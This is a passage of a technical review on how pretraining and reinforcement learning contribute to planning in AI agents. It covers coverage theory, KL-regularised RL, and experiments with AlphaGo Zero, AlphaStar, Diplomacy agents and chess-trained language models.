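Cov(N) = the probability that π_data(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≥ N

for a prompt x and an answer y drawn from the training distribution π_data. It is the share of answers that the model makes at least N times too rare. A low value is necessary and sufficient for success when one draws about N answers and keeps the best.

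Their main theorem shows that next-token prediction lowers Cov(N) as training data grows, and can lower it much faster than it lowers the prediction error over whole answers. For example, suppose an answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a training set of 500 examples does not contain it. The model may then give it probability zero, which makes the KL divergence from the true distribution infinite but hardly affects coverage, because the model fails on only 0.1% of cases. Prediction error also accumulates over a long answer, whereas the bound on coverage barely depends on length in the cases that Chen and colleagues work out.

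The theorem makes the idealised assumptions that the network can represent the data distribution and that training finds the best fit. More importantly here, it also assumes that the training data already contain good answers to the task with reasonable probability. Without such data, Chen and colleagues see "little hope" that pretraining will supply coverage. This last assumption is plausible for mathematics and coding, because human text contains a great many proofs and programs, but much less plausible for planning in an environment that nobody has written about.

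Their necessity result applies to picking the best of N samples. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that coverage could get worse while prediction error was still improving, so the model with the lowest prediction error isn't always the best starting point for RL.

### Reinforcement learning as reweighting

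The KL penalty makes the role of the prior explicit. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof takes one line of algebra, which rewrites the objective for a policy π as β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the result was already known in research that treats control as a kind of inference. In Bayesian terms, the pretrained model is the prior and the reward is the evidence.

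With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, RL multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A correct answer with a prior probability of 1.2% rises to 99.6%, while one with a prior of one in a billion reaches only 0.002%. An answer with a prior of zero would stay at zero, although a language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero.

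At the β of 0.001 that both DeepSeek and Shen and colleagues used, the factor is about 10⁴³⁴, which would raise even the uniform policy's probability of 10⁻³⁴ to nearly 1. So at the settings developers use, the penalty doesn't keep improbable answers out of the optimal policy. Training fails to find them because it never samples them. The formula doesn't capture this because it describes only the optimal policy, not how training reaches it.

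The formula also implies that two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. If the starting model writes a correct solution in one style three times as often as in another, the optimal policy keeps the ratio at three to one. RL of this kind therefore creates no incentive to remove human habits that don't affect the reward.

Real training departs from the formula in several ways. R1-Zero's developers repeatedly updated the reference model. If each stage had reached its optimum, the factors would have multiplied and the original prior would have had less and less influence. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers, even if those answers lack variety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early. Korbak and colleagues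 also concede that their account doesn't explain some regularities in training, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### How many bits a reward carries

Information theory offers another way to compare the two kinds of training. A reward of 0 or 1 carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the chance of success. The maximum is one bit, at p = 0.5. At the 1.2% success rate in the example it is 0.09 bits, and for the uniform policy it is effectively nothing. A token of text carries −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability that the model gave it, so a token predicted with probability 1/4 carries two bits.

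By this measure, R1-Zero's correctness rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits. Assuming two bits per token, its 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens carried about 30 trillion bits, more than five million times as much. The results of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games carried at most 70 million bits.

The same arithmetic shows how a few bits can be enough. Picking out one sequence of 20 decisions with 50 options each takes 113 bits. The 80% prior supplies about 106 of them, leaving only 6.4 to find.

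There are good reasons not to read much into such totals. Most of the bits in a text concern wording, names and other details that have no bearing on planning, whereas a reward always concerns success at the task. Agents can also learn from feedback other than reward, as AlphaZero and MuZero do from search-based training targets.

AlphaZero also shows that counting bits ignores computation. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and since the results of a search follow from the rules, a search adds no information in this sense. Yet AlphaZero got most of its skill from search. Counting bits is therefore a poor guide to self-play with search, though it is a reasonable guide to GRPO, which reduces a whole answer to a single number. Foster and colleagues' theorem also suggests that computation matters, since in their setting a clever enough algorithm needs few rewards even from a bad starting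 model.

### General agents must contain a world model

The theory so far favours pretraining, but *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) is more encouraging for agents that learn by RL alone. It proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can recover this model from the agent's policy.

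For example, suppose a lock opens on 70% of attempts, and an agent must try it ten times. Before it starts, it chooses between two goals: "the lock opens more than r times" and "the lock opens at most r times". A competent agent chooses the first goal when r is 6 or less and the second when r is 7 or more. We can infer from this switch that the agent puts the lock's probability of opening near 0.7, even if it was never trained to predict anything. More attempts make the inference more precise, and goals about other actions reveal the rest of the agent's model.

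The theorem implies that if RL from random weights produced a general planner, it would also have produced a world model, without human text. It doesn't show that RL can produce such a planner or how many episodes that would take. The theorem applies equally to pretrained agents, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as a reason to train language models directly to predict how environments respond.

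No current agent clearly meets the theorem's conditions. The original result assumes that the agent can fully observe the state of its environment, as it can in chess but not in most work on a computer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with an incomplete view. The requirement that an agent be competent at many goals is harder to meet. AlphaZero pursues a single goal, so the theorem implies nothing about what its network contains. Even if an agent's choices reveal a world model, the agent might not use that model to plan, and researchers can find out whether it does only by looking inside the network.

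### Learning depth-first search from reward alone

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that a small transformer can learn a search procedure with no demonstrations. The agent starts at the root of a hidden tree in which every internal node has k branches and one leaf is the goal. At each step it sees which node it is on and whether that node is internal, a dead end or the goal. It can move down any branch or back up. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An illegal move, such as repeating an action already tried at that node, ends the episode.

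Depth-first search, the natural solution, follows a branch to its end, backs up from a dead end, and tries the next branch. Yang and colleagues' transformer does this with two attention heads, components that look up information from earlier steps. One head finds which branches the agent has already tried at the current node and lowers their scores. The other detects a dead end and raises the score for backing up.

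The proof covers two stages of training. On trees one level deep, the agent learns to back out of dead ends and not to repeat itself. On trees two levels deep, it learns to leave an internal node once it has tried all the branches below. The resulting policy succeeds on deeper trees without training on them. If some branches are more likely to hold the goal, discounting later rewards makes the agent learn to try those first.

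This is consistent with the results on coverage, because starting with easy trees lets the agent reach the goal often enough to learn, as a prior otherwise would. In a tree with three branches and one level, an agent choosing uniformly among its four actions finds the goal in about 28% of episodes. In a tree ten levels deep, it would go straight to the goal in about one episode in a million. A person chose the order of the trees, as a person would have to for most tasks without self-play.

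The network is also much simpler than a real one. Yang and colleagues fix most of its attention weights at zero and give each node, action and label its own distinct code, so the agent never has to work out where it is from raw text or pixels. The environment reliably marks every dead end, whereas a half-written proof has no such markers. The agent searches by moving through the tree without predicting what it will find, so it does not plan in the sense defined earlier. However, a language model that writes out and abandons candidate lines could use the same procedure on its own text.

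## Game agents trained with and without human data

Between 2017 and 2022, DeepMind and Meta trained several game agents both with and without human examples. These agents allow a direct comparison between starting from human examples and starting at random, which is not yet possible with large language models.

### Go

AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random weights with nearly the same training loop as AlphaZero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also trained a second network of identical design to imitate moves from a large collection of amateur games. Both networks trained for three days. On professional games, the imitator picked the human's move in 54.3% of positions and the self-play network in 49.0%. But when each guided a search, the self-play network was beating the imitator within 24 hours of training. It also predicted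 the winners of the professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (The paper's main text claims the opposite, but these figures come from its own data tables.)

AlphaGo Zero's network had never seen a human game, yet it agreed with professionals' moves about half the time. Most human habits in Go exist because they help players win, so self-play can rediscover them. AlphaGo Zero found several standard corner sequences and later came to prefer previously unknown variants. It understood ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

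This experiment compares imitation alone with RL alone, so it can't show whether human games make a good or bad starting point for RL. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, can't show this either, because AlphaGo Lee started from human games but also had an older network design. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design each added about 600 Elo rating points. With a gap of 1,200 points, the stronger side is expected to win 999 games in 1,000, so the design changes alone could explain the result.

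AlphaGo Master allows a fairer comparison. It was initialised from human games but used AlphaGo Zero's network design and RL algorithm, and it lost 89–11 to a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. But Master also used handcrafted input features and fast simulated playouts, so the human games may not explain its defeat. They didn't limit Master to human-level play, since it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

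In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled version on a 9×9 board. One agent learned by RL from scratch. Others first imitated games by the top 100 players, then trained by RL with a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. The from-scratch agent won every game against an agent trained only by imitation. Against the agents trained by imitation and then RL, it won 66% of games when the penalty weight was 0.1 and 92% when it was 0.5.

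So agents did worse the more tightly the penalty held them to human play. This doesn't show that human games are a bad place to start. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, starting from human games and starting from scratch could lead to the same policy. The penalties were also far heavier than DeepSeek's 0.001. By the reweighting formula in the previous section, with rewards of 0 and 1, a weight of 0.5 lets RL multiply the odds of a winning answer by only about 7.

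### StarCraft

StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's agent AlphaStar, which began by imitating 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of human players. It then trained by RL for 44 days in a league of agents that included earlier versions of itself and others trained to find its weaknesses. AlphaStar was better than 84% of ranked players after imitation alone and better than 99.8% after the league training.

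To see how much the human data mattered, Vinyals and colleagues ran a smaller version of the training with one map, one match-up and a limit of 10 billion steps:

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies sampled from human games for the agent to follow | 1,540 |

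On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0 and the game's own "very easy" bot is rated 418, so the agent trained from scratch with RL was weaker than the very easy bot.

Human initialisation wasn't enough for RL to make much progress: RL improved on imitation by only 84 points. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points. A similar penalty made agents weaker in 9×9 Go, so these opposite effects need explaining.

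Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so RL makes it less likely to build them. To learn that aircraft are useful, it would have to build them and use them well by chance, over thousands of steps. The penalty keeps the agent from abandoning such strategies before it has learned to carry them out. In 9×9 Go, the agent trained from scratch could find good strategies without help, so a penalty mostly kept the other agents from finding them.

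Exploration is harder in StarCraft than in Go. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, while a Go player has at most 362. AlphaGo Zero also used the exact rules to search ahead, which gave it a training target for every move. AlphaStar had no search and learned mainly from the results of games containing thousands of actions. Those results were probably uninformative at first, because a StarCraft player loses only when all its buildings are gone, which a random opponent would rarely achieve. In Go, even two random players produce a winner, because the rules score the final board. The version of AlphaStar trained from scratch also used self-play, so an equally weak opponent isn't always enough to get learning started.

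The ablation tested one algorithm with a limited budget, and a better algorithm or a longer run might have achieved more. OpenAI Five, which beat professionals at the team game Dota 2, avoided imitation by using handcrafted rewards, which also supply human knowledge. Later StarCraft developers continued to use human games, and *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an agent that also began by imitating replays.

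### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. In the "no-press" version players cannot talk, but *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design still prevents anyone from winning without help. For example, one player's unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly.

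In Diplomacy, a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn. Earlier researchers dealt with this by starting from human play. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained their agent DipNet on more than 150,000 human games before applying reinforcement learning. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the size of the action space does not by itself make human games necessary. Its agent, DORA, started from random weights and scored 87% over 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of the game.

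DORA can calculate the exact result of any set of orders. On each turn it looks one turn ahead, considers a short list of candidate actions for each player, and estimates an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Its networks then learn from that equilibrium. Random sampling almost never finds good actions for the list. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues show, only two actions would dislodge a key French unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA instead creates new candidates by taking actions that already look good and changing the orders in one small area of the map. In a test of the training method, this raised the agent's rating from 927 to 1,023, while adding random actions raised it only to 956.

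The results were different in the seven-player game, where equally good agents should each score about 14.3% on average. A single DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, scored 11.0%. When Bakhtin and colleagues reversed the line-up, a single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. They also trained DORA twice with different random seeds. A single DORA from one run, playing with six from the other, scored only 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run it came from.

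Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the existence of many equilibria. Suppose two allies can attack a province with either one's army, as long as the other supports it. Either arrangement works, but the attack fails if the allies expect different ones. Chess doesn't have this problem because it has two players and one's gain is the other's loss. In a balanced game of this kind, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an even result on average, whatever the opponent does. There is no such guarantee in games with allies, even with more computation.

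Starting from human games led to a different equilibrium. A version of the agent that began with networks trained on human play scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, but only 3.2% against six DORAs. Neither version is simply stronger, since how well each does depends on its opponents.

### Keeping an agent close to human play

A human starting point helps, but self-play can still drift away from it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore built human play into the search itself. They trained an imitation policy τ on human games and had each player i in the search maximise

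expected value − λᵢ × KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where πᵢ is the player's policy and λᵢ is the weight of the penalty. As the search runs, its solution approaches the reweighted prior that Korbak and colleagues derived for language models, with human play as the prior and an action's estimated value as the reward.

Suppose λ is 0.1, and humans choose one form of support 90% of the time and another 10%. If both are equally valuable, the agent keeps the nine-to-one ratio and so follows the human convention. If the rarer form is worth 0.3 more, its odds rise by a factor of about 20, which is enough for the agent to depart from the convention and choose it 69% of the time.

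The researchers modelled the other players with a range of λ values, since some may play closer to the imitation policy than others, and used a low λ for the agent's own moves. The agent therefore predicts human-like play from the others and searches for a strong response to it. The researchers ran self-play RL with this search and called the resulting agent Diplodocus.

The researchers then held a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one bot and six anonymous humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. This is better evidence of compatibility with people than the DORA experiments, which used bots trained on human games as stand-ins. The tournament doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, but the researchers also report that human initialisation without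 the penalty still led to policies that deviated from human-compatible play.

### When human data matters

| Game | Choices at each step | Exact rules used for look-ahead | Needs allies | Result without human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | At most 362 | Yes | No | Superhuman |
| StarCraft II | About 10²⁶ | No | No | Weaker than the "very easy" bot after limited training |
| Diplomacy, two players | Often more than 10²⁰ | Yes | No | Superhuman |
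| Diplomacy, seven players | Often more than 10²⁰ | Yes | Yes | Strong among its own copies, below par among agents trained on human games |

StarCraft and two-player Diplomacy both have enormous action spaces, but only the Diplomacy agent, DORA, learned well from scratch. One plausible reason is that DORA had an exact simulator, so it could try out candidate actions before choosing one. Another is that Diplomacy requires far fewer decisions per game, so each game's outcome gives more information about each decision. The games differ in too many ways to separate these two explanations.

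The two versions of Diplomacy make a closer comparison, since they share a map and nearly all their rules. Human data became important in the version where other players' conventions mattered. In StarCraft, human data helped the agent find strategies that would win against anyone, and better exploration could replace it. But a Diplomacy agent could not learn through better exploration which of several workable conventions its human allies use.

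### From AlphaGo to language models

Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who thought AlphaGo Zero's results suggested that RL-based AIs could perform much better than those relying on human expertise. Han and colleagues extend the argument to language models, which developers pretrain on human text and then train with RL, much as DeepMind trained AlphaGo. They argue that because AlphaZero did better without human data, language models might reason better if they learned from reward from the start. David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that learning from experience will overtake learning from human data.

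This argument assumes that human games held AlphaGo back, but the Go experiments show that the evidence for this is weaker than the 100–0 score suggests. Human examples also don't have to limit how strong an agent becomes. After starting from imitation, AlphaStar rose from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2%, and AlphaGo Master became superhuman.

The argument's analogy between pretraining and AlphaGo's human games is also imperfect. AlphaGo's programmers supplied the rules of Go separately, so the games only had to teach it which moves were good. A language model learns both what a question means and how people answer it from the same text, so without pretraining it would need another way to learn what the question means. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped supervised examples of reasoning but kept pretraining, may be as close as language models have come to AlphaZero's training without human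 games.

Language tasks would also have to offer the conditions that made self-play work in Go. A few, such as writing proofs, partly do. The effect of adding a token to a proof is exactly predictable, and a program may be able to check the finished proof. But a random string of tokens is almost never a valid proof, so learning to write proofs from scratch is more like learning StarCraft than Go. For work such as running a business, developers also lack an exact simulator.

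Most language tasks resemble seven-player Diplomacy because they involve people. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that an agent trained from scratch to communicate freely in a cooperative game would almost certainly not develop English. It wouldn't need English to write proofs for a proof checker, but it would need it to give people advice they can understand.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that researchers often need human data only until their methods improve. Minecraft supports this reply better than StarCraft does. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) had to imitate human play before RL could teach it to make diamond tools, but the later agent DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds without human data.

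Han and colleagues agree that starting RL on English is infeasible with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. They propose to train a model by RL on synthetic tasks with few tokens, make the tasks gradually harder, and then transfer the model's middle layers to language. A separate memory would store facts. Human text would still teach the model language and supply knowledge, but the model would learn to reason before seeing any.

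This reply answers the objections about English and vocabulary size only if reasoning learned in small artificial tasks carries over to language, and Han and colleagues concede that it may not. In their language-model experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions about perpendicular vectors. The model scored 89% on test questions before this training, 93% after RL alone, and 80% after supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. The result is a reason to be careful with demonstrations that give answers without reasoning. But both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model could do without pretraining.

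## Experiments that vary pretraining before reinforcement learning

Researchers can measure what pretraining contributes by pretraining copies of a model on different amounts of data, giving each the same RL, and comparing the results. This is too expensive with large language models, and their training text is too large and varied for anyone to know exactly what they learned from it. Shen and colleagues ran the experiment with their small chess models, which were trained only on chess moves.

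### Thirty-six combinations of pretraining and RL

The models came in ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and were pretrained on between about 200 million and 52 billion tokens of human games. They then went through the two stages described earlier, fine-tuning on written lines of play and RL on puzzles. One of the pretrained models generated the lines in the fine-tuning examples, so this stage taught the models to write out lines and choose between them without showing them which moves a chess engine would consider.

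For the main comparison, the researchers took models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) at several points in their pretraining. They gave each copy the same fine-tuning and then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL, which made 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They tested the resulting models on 1,480 puzzles at five levels of difficulty.

Models with a lower pretraining loss, meaning less error in predicting the next token of human games they had not seen, scored higher on puzzles after RL. The rank correlation between loss and puzzle score was −0.93 after a little RL and −0.99 after a lot. The correlation was weaker before RL. So a long RL run did not erase the differences between starting points, even though pretraining had only taught the models to predict human moves, many of which are mistakes.

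Shen and colleagues summarise the results in a formula for pass@1, the share of puzzles solved in one attempt:

pass@1 = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the computation used for RL. C_ref is a fixed reference value of C, at which the score is f(L). The slope g is the number of points gained each time C grows tenfold.

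As a made-up example, a well-pretrained model might have f = 50% and g = 8 points, and a poorly pretrained one f = 40% and g = 5 points. With a tenth of the reference computation they would score 42% and 35%. At the reference amount they would score 50% and 40%, so the gap would grow from 7 points to 10. The real models showed the same pattern. The slope g rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, and model size had a smaller positive effect, so extra pretraining both raised the score and made RL improve it faster.

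The formula can't hold indefinitely, since scores can't exceed 100%, and Shen and colleagues present it as a local trend for puzzles the models have not yet mastered. The 36 combinations vary only model size and the amount of pretraining, so they don't show what would happen if the models learned from much weaker or much stronger players.

Someone with a fixed compute budget has to decide when to stop pretraining and start RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Shen and colleagues used their formula to estimate the best RL share for other sizes, and got about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one with 680 million. In all these cases, most of the compute still goes to pretraining.

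To check the pattern in mathematics, they also pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mostly mathematical text, saved 14 versions of it between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and RL. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and versions pretrained on more tokens improved faster. The check covered only one model size and one training run, but it suggests that the pattern isn't limited to chess.

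### What RL changed on easy and hard puzzles

RL might simply shift probability toward the moves a model already made most often. If so, the new probability of each move should be close to the old probability raised to some power, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With a power of 2, for example, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. The order of the moves never changes, so if the most likely move was wrong before RL, it would still be the most likely move afterwards.

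Shen and colleagues tested this and found that it describes the average effect only moderately well, because the best-fitting power varied widely between positions. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. It also more often strengthened the model's top-ranked move when that move was wrong, while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

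In the earlier example, the model might give the knight sacrifice on g6 a probability of 2% before RL and a quiet retreat 70%. RL might then make the sacrifice one of the model's main candidates, or it might raise the retreat to 90%. The test puzzles did not appear in training, so either change would come from habits the model formed on other puzzles, and those habits can be wrong for the test puzzle.

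This mixture helps explain why, in the same study, RL steadily raised pass@1 but barely changed pass@16 in the larger models, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Pass@16 is the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts. Extra pretraining often raised it more than RL did with the same amount of computation.

### Why general language models stall at chess

Shen and colleagues trained their models on chess before RL began. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied RL to general language models with no special chess training, Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each prompt gave a position from a Lichess puzzle and a list of the legal moves, and the model had to reason and then name the best move.

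The researchers tried two rewards. The first was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The second was the move's chance of winning, as estimated by a chess network built by DeepMind. With the all-or-nothing reward, two of the three models failed completely. The graded reward usually worked better, since it scores a mediocre move above a terrible one even when none of the model's attempts is the best move. But every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of puzzles, while chess models with a rating of 1800 solve 66.5%.

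The models could have stalled because they lacked knowledge, were too small or had too little training. Scarce rewards are an unlikely cause, because the graded reward gave the models something to learn from on nearly every attempt.

#### Missing knowledge

Hwang and colleagues favour missing knowledge as the explanation. Before any chess training, they gave the models a position and up to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. Every model scored 0%, though the test is strict because the model must write out the whole board in a compact notation. When the models had to choose the better of two moves, none scored above 54%, and guessing would score 50%.

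Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before starting RL. The models then wrote fuller analyses, but their performance levelled off at about the same point, and Llama did worse than it had without the fine-tuning. This suggests that their style of reasoning wasn't what limited them. It doesn't prove that they were limited by a lack of chess knowledge, since the researchers didn't try adding a large amount of it and then repeating the RL.

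Dionisopoulos and colleagues later did something close to this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a sibling of one of Hwang and colleagues' models, on 120 million tokens, mostly board positions with the best move or the best line of play. After RL, the model beat gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 17 times as many parameters, on several chess tests. Across their experiments, a model did better after RL if it had scored well before RL and if the moves it mentioned in its reasoning had been legal.

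They also tried fine-tuning on written demonstrations of tree search, which made the model worse. The demonstrations were accurate but consisted mostly of stock phrases. After training on them, a small test model could predict 71% of the tokens almost with certainty, so there was little left to learn from them. Like the o3 experiment, this suggests that the models needed to learn about chess positions more than a procedure for reasoning.

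*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reaches the same diagnosis and offers a reason why mathematics is different. The web contains many worked solutions to mathematics problems, but people who analyse chess games rarely write out their reasoning step by step.

#### Model size

Model size explains less. The DeepMind network that supplied Hwang and colleagues' graded rewards solves 95.4% of Lichess puzzles with 270 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as their smallest model. It learned from 15 billion moves that Stockfish had evaluated. Because the network can only play chess, its result shows only that a network doesn't need to be large to solve chess puzzles.

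*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a general model, Qwen3-8B, on conversations about chess and on games between language models, then trained it by RL with rewards from Stockfish. The trained model solved 10.5% of 1,008 puzzles. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family without this chess training, solved 9.1%. These figures are not comparable with Hwang and colleagues' because the puzzles and prompts differed. OpenAI's o3 solved 55.6%, so a general language model can do far better, but OpenAI has not published o3's size or training data. All these models date from 2025.

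ChessArena also shows that knowing the rules isn't enough to solve chess puzzles. Liu and colleagues asked each model to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro named every piece correctly, and 98.5% of the moves it listed were legal, but it solved only 14% of the puzzles. For their own model, fine-tuning on chess data raised the share of pieces named correctly from 36% to 70.5%, and RL raised it to 79%, so most of the gain came from the chess data.

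#### Training length

Nobody has run Hwang and colleagues' setup for much longer to test the effect of training length directly. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, pass@1 was still rising after thousands of steps, so a longer run might have helped a little. But their results also imply that a poorly prepared model improves slowly, however long it is trained. Missing knowledge is the best-supported explanation, if that includes knowing what good moves look like as well as knowing the rules.

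### The pass@k argument

Hwang and colleagues take their result as support for the view that RL only amplifies what a model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models before and after RL by giving each one many attempts at every problem.

In a made-up example with 100 problems, a model before RL has a 20% chance of solving each of 60 problems, a 2% chance of solving each of another 30, and no chance of solving the last 10. RL raises the chance to 80% on the first 60 problems but lowers it to 0.1% on the next 30.

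| Attempts per problem (k) | pass@k before RL | pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 48.0% |
| 8 | 54.4% | 60.2% |
| 16 | 66.6% | 60.5% |
| 256 | 89.8% | 66.8% |

The trained model scores almost four times as high as the original on a single attempt, but the original solves 23 more problems when each model gets 256 attempts. RL has made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but the model now almost never solves some that it used to solve occasionally.

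Yue and colleagues found curves like these in mathematics, programming and problems with images, across several model families. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In a training run of their own, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could solve. Results differed little among the six RL algorithms they tried.

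One possible reason is that RL makes a model's answers less varied, so extra attempts add less. The researchers tested this by sampling more randomly from the trained model until its answers were as varied as the base model's. The trained model still fell behind the base model at large k, so lost variety is only part of the explanation.

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from another model's written solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. They conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, but current RL methods do not.

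### Problems with the measurement

A model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the reasoning. The base model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 very hard questions it answered in a benchmark of school mathematics, and for five of the six AIME questions they could judge. These samples are small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

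Large values of k also make the word "solvable" hard to interpret. With enough attempts, even random tokens would spell out a correct proof. Yue and colleagues recognise this and point out that 128 or 1,024 attempts are a practical number. But with that many attempts, a problem that the base model would solve once in 100,000 tries will almost certainly count as unsolvable, just like one it could never solve. A correct answer on the 200th try may also be of little use to someone who wants one good answer and has no checker to pick it out.

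Their evidence that RL-trained models reason in ways already available to the base model is weaker. They measured the base model's perplexity, which is higher for text the model considers less probable, on the trained model's answers. It was no higher than on the base model's own answers. This test used only two problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in an answer, which could hide a rare but decisive idea. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a single token to which the base model gave a probability of one in a million would raise perplexity by only 1.4%.

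### Longer training and curricula

Perhaps RL adds little because developers stop too soon. The developers of ProRL, a training method from 2025, argued that a model can go beyond its base with enough RL. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The researchers trained it on a wide mix of tasks and periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. The trained model improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains are large for such a small model, but they weren't measured at large k, so they don't answer Yue and colleagues. A base model might solve many of the same logic puzzles if it had 256 attempts.

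Cai and colleagues, whose curriculum method was described earlier, did make that comparison. Ordinary RL changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 points across their five models, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' results. Their curriculum raised pass@256, but it relied on a teacher's worked solutions, and Yue and colleagues had already found that such solutions could extend the range of problems a model can solve. The new finding is that the curriculum needed only a small number of them.

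### Composing old skills

A different reply is that RL can build new skills out of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with functions that transform strings of letters. Suppose a model knows that f moves the first letter to the end and that g turns letters into capitals. To work out f(g(x)), it must apply g and then apply f to the result. Yuan and colleagues report that models learned to combine functions this way during RL, which they regard as a new skill.

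RL on separate skills doesn't automatically teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by RL on each of two mathematical skills separately, then tested them on problems that needed both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but almost always failed to combine them. On problems that needed a different strategy, their scores stayed close to zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improves the separate skills.

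Including combined tasks in RL helps if the model sometimes solves them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems in pairs, so that the answer to one became part of the other. After RL on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%.

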